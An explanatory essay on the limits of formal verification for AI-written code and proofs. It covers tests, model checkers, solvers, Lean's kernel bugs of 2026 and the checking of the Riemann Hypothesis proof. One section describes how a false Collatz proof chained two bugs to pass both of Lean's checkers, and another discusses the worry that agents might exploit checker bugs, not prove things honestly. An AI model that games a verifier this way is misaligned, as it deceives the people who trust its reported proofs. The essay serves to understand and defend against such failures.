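# What formal verification does and does not guarantee for AI-generated code and plans

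## What tests, model checkers, solvers and proof assistants each establish

Formal verification uses a machine to check, with mathematical methods, that a program, design or plan satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement of the required behaviour. The method is decades old and has been used to build well-known software, including the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert, but most working programmers have never used it, mainly because it takes so much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, reports that as of 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of C, and that proving them correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

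AI systems have started to reduce that cost. They now write proofs as well as programs, and more of both than anyone can read, so people increasingly rely on reports that a check has passed. The value of such a report depends first on which tool produced it. A very small program can show the differences.

### One order, two refunds

A shop asks an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task by itself, here writing and running code) for a function that handles refunds on an order priced at 100. The agent writes this:

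```
total := 0                    // paid back so far on this order

refund(r):
    if 0 < r and r <= 100:
        pay r
        total := total + r
    else:
        refuse
```

The shop's specification requires only that every refund r be positive and at most the price (0 < r ≤ 100). The function satisfies it, so if a bug means a departure from the specification, the program has none. Yet a customer who asks for two refunds of 60 receives both, and the shop pays back 120 on an order of 100.

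Testing takes the least effort of these methods. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose the agent supplies five tests, in which the program accepts refund requests for 60 and 100 and refuses requests for 0, −5 and 101. All five pass, which establishes that the program handles those five requests as expected. The inputs are sensible, since most are at or near the edges of the permitted range, but each test starts with a fresh order, so none of them can reveal the overpayment. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, points out that such tests also pass when the developer and the AI model have both forgotten the same edge case. It recommends property-based testing, in which a tool generates thousands of random inputs and checks a general rule on each. This covers many more inputs, but someone still has to supply the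 right rule. If the rule is 0 < r ≤ 100, a million random pairs of refunds will all obey it, including pairs that add up to more than 100.

A tester also can't try every combination of inputs. A computer can test a single call on all of the about 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit integer, but two calls in a row have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of values.

A model checker attacks the problem of sequences directly. It takes a description of a system as states and steps, and explores the states that the system can reach, often up to a size limit, in search of one that violates a property. For the refund program a state could consist of the total paid and the number of refunds so far, and a step could be a refund of any whole amount from 1 to 100. With a limit of three refunds there are a million full sequences, but a great many of them arrive at the same total, and the checker has only 598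 distinct states to visit. It visits all of them. If the property is the shop's one-line specification, it finds no violation, because every step does pay between 1 and 100. Add a second property, that the total never exceeds 100, and the checker stops almost at once and prints a trace: nothing paid, 60 paid, 120 paid. (It might equally print 1 and then 101. Any pair that goes over the price will do.)

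*Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+*, by Lamport, Matthews and colleagues, describes a checker of this kind, called TLC, which always prints a trace with the fewest possible steps for such a violation. The paper also gives an example of an error that the size limit could hide. Before TLC existed, the team was writing a proof by hand when they found an error in a multiprocessor's cache-coherence protocol, the rules by which processors keep their copies of memory in agreement. The simplest scenario showing the error needed four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages, and the team believed that no model checker could have searched an instance that large. When they later applied TLC to the protocol of a successor machine, the largest instances they could feasibly check had three processors and one cache line, so a clean result would not rule out errors that appear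 only in larger instances. TLC still found about 90% of some 70 errors in the successor's specification, not counting simple slips.

A program verifier, such as Dafny, Verus or SPARK, checks code for every input without running it. The developer annotates each function with a contract. A *requires* clause states what must be true when a call begins, and an *ensures* clause states what must be true when it ends. Sireum's *assume guarantee reasoning*, a documentation page for a verification tool, explains that the function may assume the first clause and must guarantee the second. The verifier turns the code and the contract into logical formulas. It then passes them to an external solver, as explained in *Software Specification*, a set of course slides on Dafny. This is usually an SMT solver, a program such as Z3 that decides whether formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be satisfied.

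For the refund function, the formula describes a counterexample, an integer r that the function pays although r is not between 1 and 100. The solver reports that no such integer exists, and this result covers every amount. If the agent had written `0 <= r` instead of `0 < r`, the solver would have returned r = 0, even if nobody had thought to test a zero refund. According to Koenig and Leino's *A Guide to Dafny*, Dafny also proves that the code has no run-time errors, such as division by zero, and proves that it terminates, except in loops that the programmer has specially marked.

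The contract covers only one call at a time, so two refunds of 60 each satisfy it even though together they exceed the limit of 100. The verifier would expose the overpayment only if the contract also included the condition "if the total is at most 100 before the call, it is at most 100 after it". The solver would then return a counterexample such as a total of 60 and a request for 60. A test, a model checker and a program verifier could each have caught the mistake, but only if a person or an AI system had first thought to specify the limit on the total.

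### From one call to any number

The repair is short. The function should pay only if `0 < r and total + r <= 100`.

With the function repaired, the model checker can cover every state without the limit of three refunds, because the total now stays between 0 and 100 and the system has only 101 states. For an order priced at 100, that is as good as a proof. An order priced at 250 requires another run, and checking every possible price this way would never finish. Covering all prices requires an argument that does not depend on the specific price.

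The argument is by induction and relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step of the system preserves. Lamport (2018), in *Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance*, calls this an inductive invariant and lists three things to show. Let *I* be the desired property and *Inv* the proposed invariant.

1. Every initial state satisfies *Inv*.
2. If a state satisfies *Inv*, so does every state that one step can lead to.
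3. Every state that satisfies *Inv* also satisfies *I*.

The first two conditions establish that *Inv* holds in every state the system can reach, and the third establishes that *Inv* implies the property of interest, *I*. For the refunds, let P be the price (zero or more) and T the total paid, and let *Inv* and *I* both be T ≤ P. Condition 1 holds because T starts at 0. Condition 2 holds because at each step the function either refuses, leaving T unchanged, or pays r after checking that the new total, T + r, is at most P. Condition 3 is trivial because *Inv* and *I* are the same. The total therefore stays within the price after any number of refunds. The same argument fails for the original function because a permitted step leads from T = 60 to T = 120, which violates condition 2.

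The agent could instead have stored the remaining balance B, starting at P, and paid a positive request r whenever r ≤ B, subtracting r from B each time. That program is also correct, but T ≤ P is no longer enough to prove it. A state with a price of 100, a total of 100 and a balance of 50 satisfies T ≤ P, yet a refund of 50 would take the total to 150. The program can never reach this state, but T ≤ P does not rule it out. The proof needs a stronger condition, T + B = P together with B ≥ 0. Each refund moves r from B to T, so their sum stays the same, and B cannot fall below zero because r ≤ B. T ≤ P follows from these two conditions. Lamport remarks that the property one cares about is seldom its own inductive invariant, and that finding a suitable one is hard even with practice.

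Model checkers give limited help in checking that an invariant is inductive, because they must start from every state that satisfies the proposed invariant, including states the system never reaches. In one of Lamport's examples, an algorithm by which three processes take turns, an ordinary check took about ten minutes on a laptop, but the inductive check would have had to start by generating about 1.6 × 10¹³ candidate states.

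A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a program that checks proofs written in it by people or AI systems. In a proof assistant, the refund theorem can state that for every price P ≥ 0 and every finite list of requests, the total paid is at most P. It sets no bound on the amounts, the price or the length of the list. A program verifier can do much of the same job, since condition 2 is the kind of contract it handles well, but it relies on a method built into the tool to get from "each call preserves this" to "this always holds". In a proof assistant, that induction is part of the proof, and the machine checks it with the rest.

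A theorem may cover only a design, not the code that implements it. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a single-author case study of an online bank, proves invariants such as T + B = P for the bank's specification, while an AI assistant writes the code. The paper states that no proof connects the specification to the code. Runtime checks raise confidence, but they detect violations only on the paths that the program takes when it runs.

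Amazon accepted the same gap on purpose when it built Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) describes how Amazon proves properties of a model, written first in Dafny and later in Lean, then uses millions of generated inputs to test whether the production code, written in ordinary Rust, agrees with it. The proof work found four bugs in one component of Cedar, and the testing found 21 more. These results are a fair argument against treating proof and testing as rivals. The tests also covered parts that the model left out and had a verified model to compare against, so the counts do not show that testing is the stronger method.

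### The form of every guarantee

Every formal result described so far has the same shape:

> If the assumptions hold and the checker is sound, this artefact satisfies this specification.

The artefact may be a function, a compiled program, a design or a plan. Sergey writes in lecture slides on verified systems that correctness is relative to a given specification, that the proofs typically rest on assumptions nobody can prove, and that one has to trust the program that checks the proofs.

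Guarantees from testing are conditional too. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, apply the same analysis to fuzzing, a form of testing that runs a program on many generated inputs. A clean fuzzing run supports a guarantee on the assumption that the program in use will never reach a state that it did not reach during the run. For any program of real size, that is extremely unlikely. Proof replaces this assumption with others that have a decent chance of being true.

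A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim. A sound checker may still fail on true claims, for example by running out of time, but this only wastes work and doesn't mislead anyone. Tools differ considerably in how much code one must trust for soundness. In proof assistants such as Lean, that code is limited to a kernel, the small part that makes the final check of every proof. According to Lean's reference manual, large and elaborate programs called tactics search for proofs, but they must produce a complete formal proof for the kernel to check. A faulty tactic can therefore waste time but cannot, by itself, make a false theorem pass.

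An SMT solver has no such division by default. Its search procedures are large and intricate, and when it reports that no counterexample exists, it normally gives no proof that another program could check. Some solvers can produce a certificate, a record of the reasoning that a separate, smaller program can check, and in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents write such checkers. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 developers used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL from the security properties down to the C code, and a set of tools that includes the solvers Z3 and SONOLAR from the C code to the binary. They rate the assurance from those two solvers below that from Isabelle/HOL.

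The checker is only one part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check. The seL4 project publishes its list, which includes about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for one family of processors, about 1,200 lines of startup code, the correct working of the hardware, and the correct behaviour of any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. The proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the model contains every channel through which information could travel. The project states on the same page that this assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. The compiler is no longer on the list for the processors on which the team verifies the binary. On trusting the proof assistant, the project's advice is that anyone worried about the proof should worry about the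 assumptions.

The refund program also has a trusted computing base, and one assumption in it can fail. The induction treated T and r as mathematical integers, which have no largest value. Suppose the shop runs the repaired function in Java with 32-bit integers, whose largest value is 2,147,483,647, and a customer who has already received 60 requests exactly that amount. The sum `total + r` is too large for 32 bits and wraps round to −2,147,483,589. This is less than 100, so the function pays. (Writing the test as `r <= 100 - total` avoids the problem.) The proof is valid, but it applies to a program whose integers never wrap round, which is not the program the shop is running. Vojdani demonstrates the effect with the absolute-value function. Dafny verifies a model that uses unbounded integers, but a comparison with Java on 1,000 inputs finds one disagreement, at −2,147,483,648, whose positive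 counterpart does not fit in a 32-bit integer. Dafny can also reason about bounded integers, so a developer who knows about the problem can prevent it by stating the bounds. In the demonstration, an ordinary test revealed it.

Murray and van Oorschot distinguish a proof, which is deductive and concerns a formal model, from the claim "This system is secure", which is empirical and which deduction alone cannot establish. Their example is row-hammer, an attack that alters memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. A formal model normally assumes that only a write to a cell can change it, so the attack can compromise the machine even though every theorem about the model still holds. On the view they report, a proof concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions, so an assessor can examine those instead of thousands of lines of code. That is a large practical benefit, provided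 that somebody does assess the assumptions and can understand the theorem. They cite Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, who needed about a week to understand the main theorem on seL4 well enough to lecture on it.

### Three questions outside the condition

If the assumptions hold and the checker is sound, the artefact is guaranteed to satisfy the specification, but the shop can still lose money in three ways.

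The first is specification fidelity, which is how well the formal specification captures what people meant and what the world requires. In the refund program, a proof that each payment is at most 100 is correct, but the shop meant to limit the total to 100. Such weak specifications are easy to write and hard to notice. Vojdani gives Dafny a specification of absolute value that requires only a result of zero or more, and Dafny verifies a function that returns 0 for every input. His specification of sorting requires only that the output be in order, so a function that always returns the empty list passes. The property-based test of sorting in *The Specification Spectrum* has the same flaw, because it checks only that no element of the output is larger than the next. The essay offers this test as an improvement on two hand-written examples, but those examples would have caught a function that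 always returns the empty list. Expert teams face the question of fidelity too. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, warns that users may have expectations of the kernel that the proved properties do not capture.

Evidence currency is whether a proof or check still applies to the code, the tools and the state of the world when it is used. For example, an agent may correctly verify that a refund of 40 would keep a customer's total refunds within the price, but use a total that is out of date because a colleague refunded the same customer a minute earlier.

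The last of the three is authorisation, which is permission for a particular party to take a particular action, given by someone entitled to give it. A refund of 40 can be within the price and based on fresh data, but still come from an agent that the shop never allowed to issue refunds. Many organisations leave such decisions to a policy engine, which is software that applies written rules to allow or refuse a requested action. The refund invariant contains no information that such an engine could use.

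Human programmers also write weak specifications and act on stale data, and for decades the usual remedy was for other people to read the code. That remedy is becoming less workable as agents produce more code. GitHub, the largest host of software projects, reported in October 2026 that agents had started over 40% of the pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) made in September, up from 17% in March. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* (2026) reports that the number of commits, or recorded changes, rose from 1.4 billion in April to 7.4 billion in September. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), agents started 110 million pull requests in September, and projects merged 90% of the requests agents started within two weeks, compared with about 86% of those with no detectable AI involvement.

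*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) examined 308,354 commits to a set of critical open-source packages and found a marker of AI involvement on about 4% of them. This figure and the earlier, higher one count different things, and this one misses authors who used AI without saying so. Still, the difference suggests that AI use has grown more slowly in code that other software depends on than in code on average.

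Kleppmann thinks that formal verification should replace human code review where that review fails. He argues that if an AI system must deliver a proof with its code, nobody needs to read the code, and the hard part is then writing the right specification. He expects AI systems to help with that too, by translating ordinary language into a formal specification or theorem, which researchers call autoformalisation. He regards the risk of losing something in translation as manageable. He has few worries about the proof checker because it is a small program, and he considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past it.

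Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends a stricter procedure for checking them: a person writes the theorem in a trusted file, the proof is built in an isolated environment, and a second, independently written checker can also check the result alongside Lean's own kernel. The manual lists what users must still trust after this procedure, including that no single bug affects all the checkers.

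## A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

In July 2026 a false proof passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker by exploiting a different bug in each.

The proof concerned the Collatz conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted in nearly a century. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

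skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes at length from a postmortem of the incident by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, the keyword that marks a step as unfinished. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it as issue 14576. The Lean developers pushed a fix one hour later and put out a corrected release the same day.

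### Why a proof of False proves everything

In Lean, False is a proposition that has no proof. If a checker accepts a proof of it anyway, every other statement becomes provable. The classical argument starts with proofs of both P and not-P. P implies "P or Q" for any statement Q, and since not-P rules out P, Q must be true.

Lean derives any conclusion from False more directly. A proof by cases must cover each way its premise could have been proved. There is no way to prove False, so a proof by cases that starts from it has no cases to cover and is complete for any conclusion. Kumar's proof therefore contains no information about the Collatz conjecture. The same bug could have produced a proof that the conjecture is true, or that the faulty refund function never pays out more than the price of the order.

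### An argument that escaped the type check

In Lean, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. Lean's kernel checks a proof by checking types, much as a compiler does when it rejects code that adds a number to a list. If the kernel doesn't check the type of an expression, it leaves a step of the proof unchecked.

The skipped expression was in a nested inductive type. An author defines an inductive type by listing every way to build its values. For example, a family tree could be a name and a list of smaller family trees. This definition is nested because it puts the new type inside another type, the list. The kernel handles nesting by generating an auxiliary type, which here would act as a list that can hold only family trees. Types such as lists take parameters, and a parameter is "phantom" if none of the data stored in the type's values depends on it. When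 the kernel generated the auxiliary type, it dropped phantom parameters, along with the arguments that the author had supplied for them, before anything had checked the types of those arguments.

Ordinary Lean source code could not trigger this bug, because Lean's front end checks those arguments before the kernel receives them. Triggering it required metaprogramming, which uses code that runs while Lean processes a file and can pass definitions directly to the kernel. De Moura classifies the fault as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

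Nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, so the Lean bug alone would not have been enough to get the proof past both checkers. But the older version of nanoda had an unrelated bug. An expression that extracts a field from a record also names the record's type, and nanoda did not verify that name. Kumar's proof placed an expression that exploited this bug in the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, and nanoda wrongly accepted it. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) points out that the Lean bug is well suited to such combinations. Since the kernel ignored that argument, someone writing a proof could fill it with any expression that exploited a bug in the other checker.

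Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, which was fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation: models strong enough to find such a bug had just become available.

A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code, which was missing a check. Two checkers written in different languages may therefore be less independent than they look.

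### Other false proofs of 2026

A soundness bug matters more in practice if it gets past Lean's stricter procedure for untrusted proofs, which a tool called comparator carries out. A trusted file, called the challenge, states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator checks that the submitted solution proves the same statement, looks at which axioms it uses, and runs one or more kernels on the proof. It works on an export, a plain record of the finished proof, so none of the author's code runs alongside the kernel. A contributor to a Lean Zulip thread recommends challenge files that import only Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, because they give a claimed proof "a clear target".

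A few days before the Collatz episode, Patrick Hulin had found, with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, another kernel bug that allowed a proof of False. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only from a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The export stopped this bug from affecting comparator, but the Collatz bug still worked after the export, so comparator accepted the false proof as well.

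People found more bugs once they started looking. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel. Five of them fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Two of the five, the Collatz bug and an error in how the kernel recognised the type that all propositions belong to, affected people who used comparator without an additional checker such as nanoda.

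In the same year, an AI-assisted search found seven proofs of False in Rocq, whose kernel also accepted proofs it should have rejected. Comparator can't check these because it handles only Lean proofs.

The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that appeared in September is a different kind of case. Anthropic had already published a genuine proof, which its model Claude wrote in 11 days, according to TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, explains how the company produced the false one. Its staff were trying out an AI code-review method with GPT-5.6 when they found a mismatch in a Lean function that extracts part of a string. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically high position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version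 returned the whole original string. Lean's ordinary evaluation proved that the piece was empty, while native evaluation, which runs the compiled code, proved that it contained text. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

Trail of Bits say this was not a kernel soundness issue, and they are right. A proof that uses native evaluation adds an axiom to the effect that the compiled code gave the right answer, and the kernel correctly deduces what follows from it. The extra axiom appears when a user asks Lean to list what the theorem depends on. Trail of Bits do not discuss comparator, but it would reject the proof if run with only Lean's three standard axioms permitted. The fault was in compiled code beneath the logic, as was the Lean runtime bug found beneath a compression library proved correct in Lean.

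### Small kernels, several checkers, fast repair

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof depended on two distinct bugs in two implementations, but that anyone who relies on this needs current versions of both. This is a fair description of the event, because a user who had updated nanoda that week would have seen the proof fail.

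The event weakens the usual argument for having several checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives its common form, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. That is probably true, but the Collatz proof didn't need the same bug in both checkers. The argument also assumes that errors are accidental. An honest mistake is very unlikely to produce a false proof that both checkers accept, but someone searching for such a proof needs to find only one.

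In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Lean developer Breitner recalls that using several checkers served Lean well for many years, with very few serious bugs found. Then AI models became very good at finding bugs. As they also began to write more and larger proofs, people started to wonder whether an agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the work. Breitner calls this worry theoretical. He has not seen an agent try it without explicit instructions, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. The known danger therefore comes from people who ask for an exploit. This is somewhat reassuring about proofs from cooperative authors, but it is weak evidence about what more capable agents will do when a proof is hard to find and a false one would earn the same reward.

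In July, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, though Kleppmann had thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a small kernel. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded on his blog, Machine Logic, with a post titled *Why is it all in the kernel?*. He says he isn't gloating, since Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, and a monstrous new one might turn up tomorrow. But he thinks the case has lessons, and his title suggests that one is about how much to put in the kernel. Everything else depends on the kernel, so each feature added to it is another place where a mistake can let a false proof through.

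Breitner's own work shows that the question in that title is practical. He thinks the theory of nested types was always plausible and that the danger lay in the "hairy bookkeeping" of the implementation. In August he released a tool that builds any of Lean's inductive types out of five basic ones and produces ordinary Lean proofs that the result behaves as it should. If a mistake in such a tool yields a bad proof, the kernel can reject that proof, but only other checkers can catch a mistake in the kernel's own bookkeeping. The Lean developers have since begun to revise the logic so that checkers are easier to write.

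The kernel fix took an hour. For the string function, the developers merged a repair of the memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. Fast repairs protect only the users who update, and a bug may have existed long before anyone reported it. They are valuable in Lean because the proofs remain available. After a fix, anyone can run an old proof through the corrected kernel to find out whether it depended on the bug. A wrong answer from an SMT solver usually leaves no such record to recheck.

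More checkers are also being developed. Breitner counts 36 in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection that the Lean developers encouraged after the summer's bugs. He thinks adding checkers is a lesser remedy, and that the real fix is a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Mario Carneiro has worked for years on such a proof for lean4lean. Breitner did not want to wait, so on 30 July he and Claude began modifying nanoda to justify each of its steps in set theory. The method interprets every Lean expression, including every type, as a set. Whenever the checker concludes that an expression has a certain type, it must also show that the expression's set is a member of the type's set. The usual interpretation of False is the empty set, which has no members, so no expression could pass as a proof of it.

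That version handled a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, and Breitner abandoned it. By November he had replaced it with con-leche, which has a proof covering the whole checker. It was brand new when people needed it for the largest claim yet.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The conjecture, made in 1859, says where the zeta function equals zero, and it has large consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library of 17 million lines. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he conceded that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. So when he announced the proof,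 nearly all the evidence that it was valid came from proof checkers.

The Collatz disproof was suspicious from the start because extensive testing had never produced a counterexample. A false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would not raise the same suspicion, because it would reach the conclusion mathematicians expect. They have assumed for decades that the hypothesis is true, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes.

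One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in the proof. The declaration goes through four questions: whether the statement being proved is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out these questions on 12 November for any result described as checked in Lean.

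The first and third are easier here than in most cases, because the definition was already in Mathlib, fits on one line and did not come from Alpöge. Written out, it reads:

> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, … and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's library proves this statement. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, had said he was 98 or 99 percent certain of the proof but warned that one has to make sure a Lean verification proves what one wants it to prove, according to a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

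The most detailed record of the checks comes from a mathematician at MIT, Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. All 175,187 modules of the library compiled without errors, and the exported proof came to about 61.6 billion bytes. His results at the end of the first day were these:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | each module separately | accepted all |
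| nanoda | full export | accepted, in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | each module separately | accepted all, five of them after he raised a step limit |
| con-leche, newest version | full export | accepted, in just over 3 minutes |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions shipped with Lean | full export | declined |
| Lean's kernel | full export | still running |

The two programs that declined were older versions that stopped without a verdict because they did not support one kind of type in the proof. Con-ron is another checker with its own soundness proof.

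Sutherland compiled the library with Lean 4.33.1, which contains the summer's kernel fixes but also the string bug behind the September "proof" of Fermat's theorem. That bug can't have helped prove Alpöge's main theorems, because they depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and so don't use native evaluation.

The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Sutherland's own run of it had produced no verdict by the evening of the 20th. A Russian news report, *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), says that this run and his full run of comparator were still in progress on the 22nd. Somebody else may have finished sooner, since many people lent computers to the effort. The discrepancy matters little because the same kernel had already accepted every module one at a time.

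Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. Since July, the number of checkers alone has not been enough to dismiss that possibility, and lean4lean is not a fully independent check because part of it is a port. Con-leche adds more assurance because its soundness has been proved relative to set theory, which also addresses the fear that Lean's logic might be flawed. (ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* credits nanoda with the same guarantee, but the joint statement gives it only to con-leche and con-ron.) Users still have to trust Lean's own compiler, which they use to build con-leche, and the September bug was a case in which compiled code departed from its logical definition. A single false proof would have to exploit a fault of that kind in con-leche and separate faults in nanoda and Lean's kernel.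 Sutherland, whom Xataka quotes, puts the chance that something odd is going on at approximately zero. That seems reasonable, more because of the verified checker than because of the number of programs that agreed.

Others have repeated the work. ENTER.CO reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine reproduced the exported file byte for byte. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reran the checks and found no errors. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Official recognition will take longer because the institute's rules require publication, at least a two-year wait and general acceptance among mathematicians.

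Acceptance of a proof may depend on whether people understand it, which no checker tests. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human yet understands it. De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and understand, which would exclude Alpöge's library for now. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics and gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true. It has much less force for software, where the usual aim is to rule out a failure.

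De Moura faced a more basic distrust in the autumn, after OpenAI announced a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, he says mathematicians are right to ask whether Lean has bugs, and answers that community members had run the proof through checkers they built themselves. The magazine adds that mathematicians still disagree about whether the proof answers the original question, which more checkers can't resolve.

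There may eventually be evidence for the Riemann Hypothesis that does not depend on Lean. A 900-page draft by Alessandro Masullo became public on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, using a completely different approach. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, finds the draft credible and without major gaps, though Masullo says it is not fit for submission. If the draft is correct, it will confirm the theorem, but it will not show whether each of the 17 million lines is sound.

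## AI-written checkers for solver answers that cannot be inspected

The programs that accepted Alpöge's library checked a complete proof, but program verifiers such as Dafny and Verus usually get only one-word answers from an SMT solver such as Z3.

If the solver answers "satisfiable", it returns a counterexample, such as a refund of 0, which anyone can check by running the code on it. "Unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists, so the verifier accepts the code, but the solver returns nothing to inspect. A developer can therefore catch a wrong "satisfiable" in a few minutes, while a wrong "unsatisfiable" lets a faulty program pass as proved.

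Researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in solvers, most of them in Z3, according to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, a November 2026 paper by Tobias Philipp of the German security company secunet. Philipp had AI agents write programs that check solvers' answers, and had the agents prove those programs correct.

### A certificate for "unsatisfiable"

A certificate records the solver's reasoning in steps that a simpler program can check. Philipp's example has four conditions on x and y, each of which is either true or false:

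1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No choice of values meets all four, and a certificate needs only two more lines to show it:

5. x, by lines 1 and 2
6. contradiction, by lines 5, 3 and 4

To check line 5, the checker assumes that x is false. Line 1 then forces y to be true, but line 2 fails because it requires x to be true or y to be false. So x must be true. To check line 6, the checker starts with x true, as line 5 established. Line 3 then forces y to be true, and line 4 fails. The four conditions are therefore unsatisfiable, meaning that no values of x and y meet all of them.

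The line numbers after each step are hints, which the solver must supply in LRAT, the format used in this example. The checker therefore never has to search for the lines it needs, which keeps it small enough to prove correct. If line 5 cited lines 3 and 4 instead, the checker would suppose that x is false, find no contradiction and reject the certificate. A correct checker won't accept a false claim whatever certificate it is given, though checking a bad one can waste time.

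Two variables have only four combinations, which can be tried by hand, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰, so a certificate is the only practical way to check the answer. The largest certificate in Philipp's tests was 4.6 gigabytes.

Program verifiers' queries also involve arithmetic, which needs other kinds of proof step. A counterexample to the repaired refund function would be a total T and a request r that the function pays (T + r ≤ 100) even though the payment breaks the limit (101 ≤ T + r). The certificate gives a multiplier for each inequality, and the checker multiplies each by its multiplier and adds the results. Here both multipliers are 1, and the sum reduces to 101 ≤ 100, which is false, so no counterexample exists. Philipp's agents extended Z3 to write certificates with such steps. Where Z3 can't yet justify a step, it leaves a marked hole, and the checker rejects any answer that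 depends on a hole.

### Checkers that nobody reads

In network security, "zero trust" means not trusting a component merely because of its position in the network. Philipp applies the idea to both AI agents and solvers, and calls the resulting set of tools and rules a verification farm. A person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, but nobody reads the code or the proofs. The agents, nearly all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust, while the specifications for human review came to about 5,100 lines.

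Philipp freezes a specification after review, and the agents' working environment then blocks any change to it by an agent implementing it. An agent that finds the specification unworkable can report the problem with evidence but can't edit the specification.

For most certificate formats, separate agents then build two checkers. Isabelle generates the first from a theory that includes a soundness proof. The second is a much faster Rust program that the agents verify with Verus. When both are run, a false certificate must pass both to be accepted. The format for queries about fixed-width binary and floating-point numbers has only one checker. Every product also has a manifest listing what its users must still trust. A separate agent repeats all the checks from a clean start before accepting any work.

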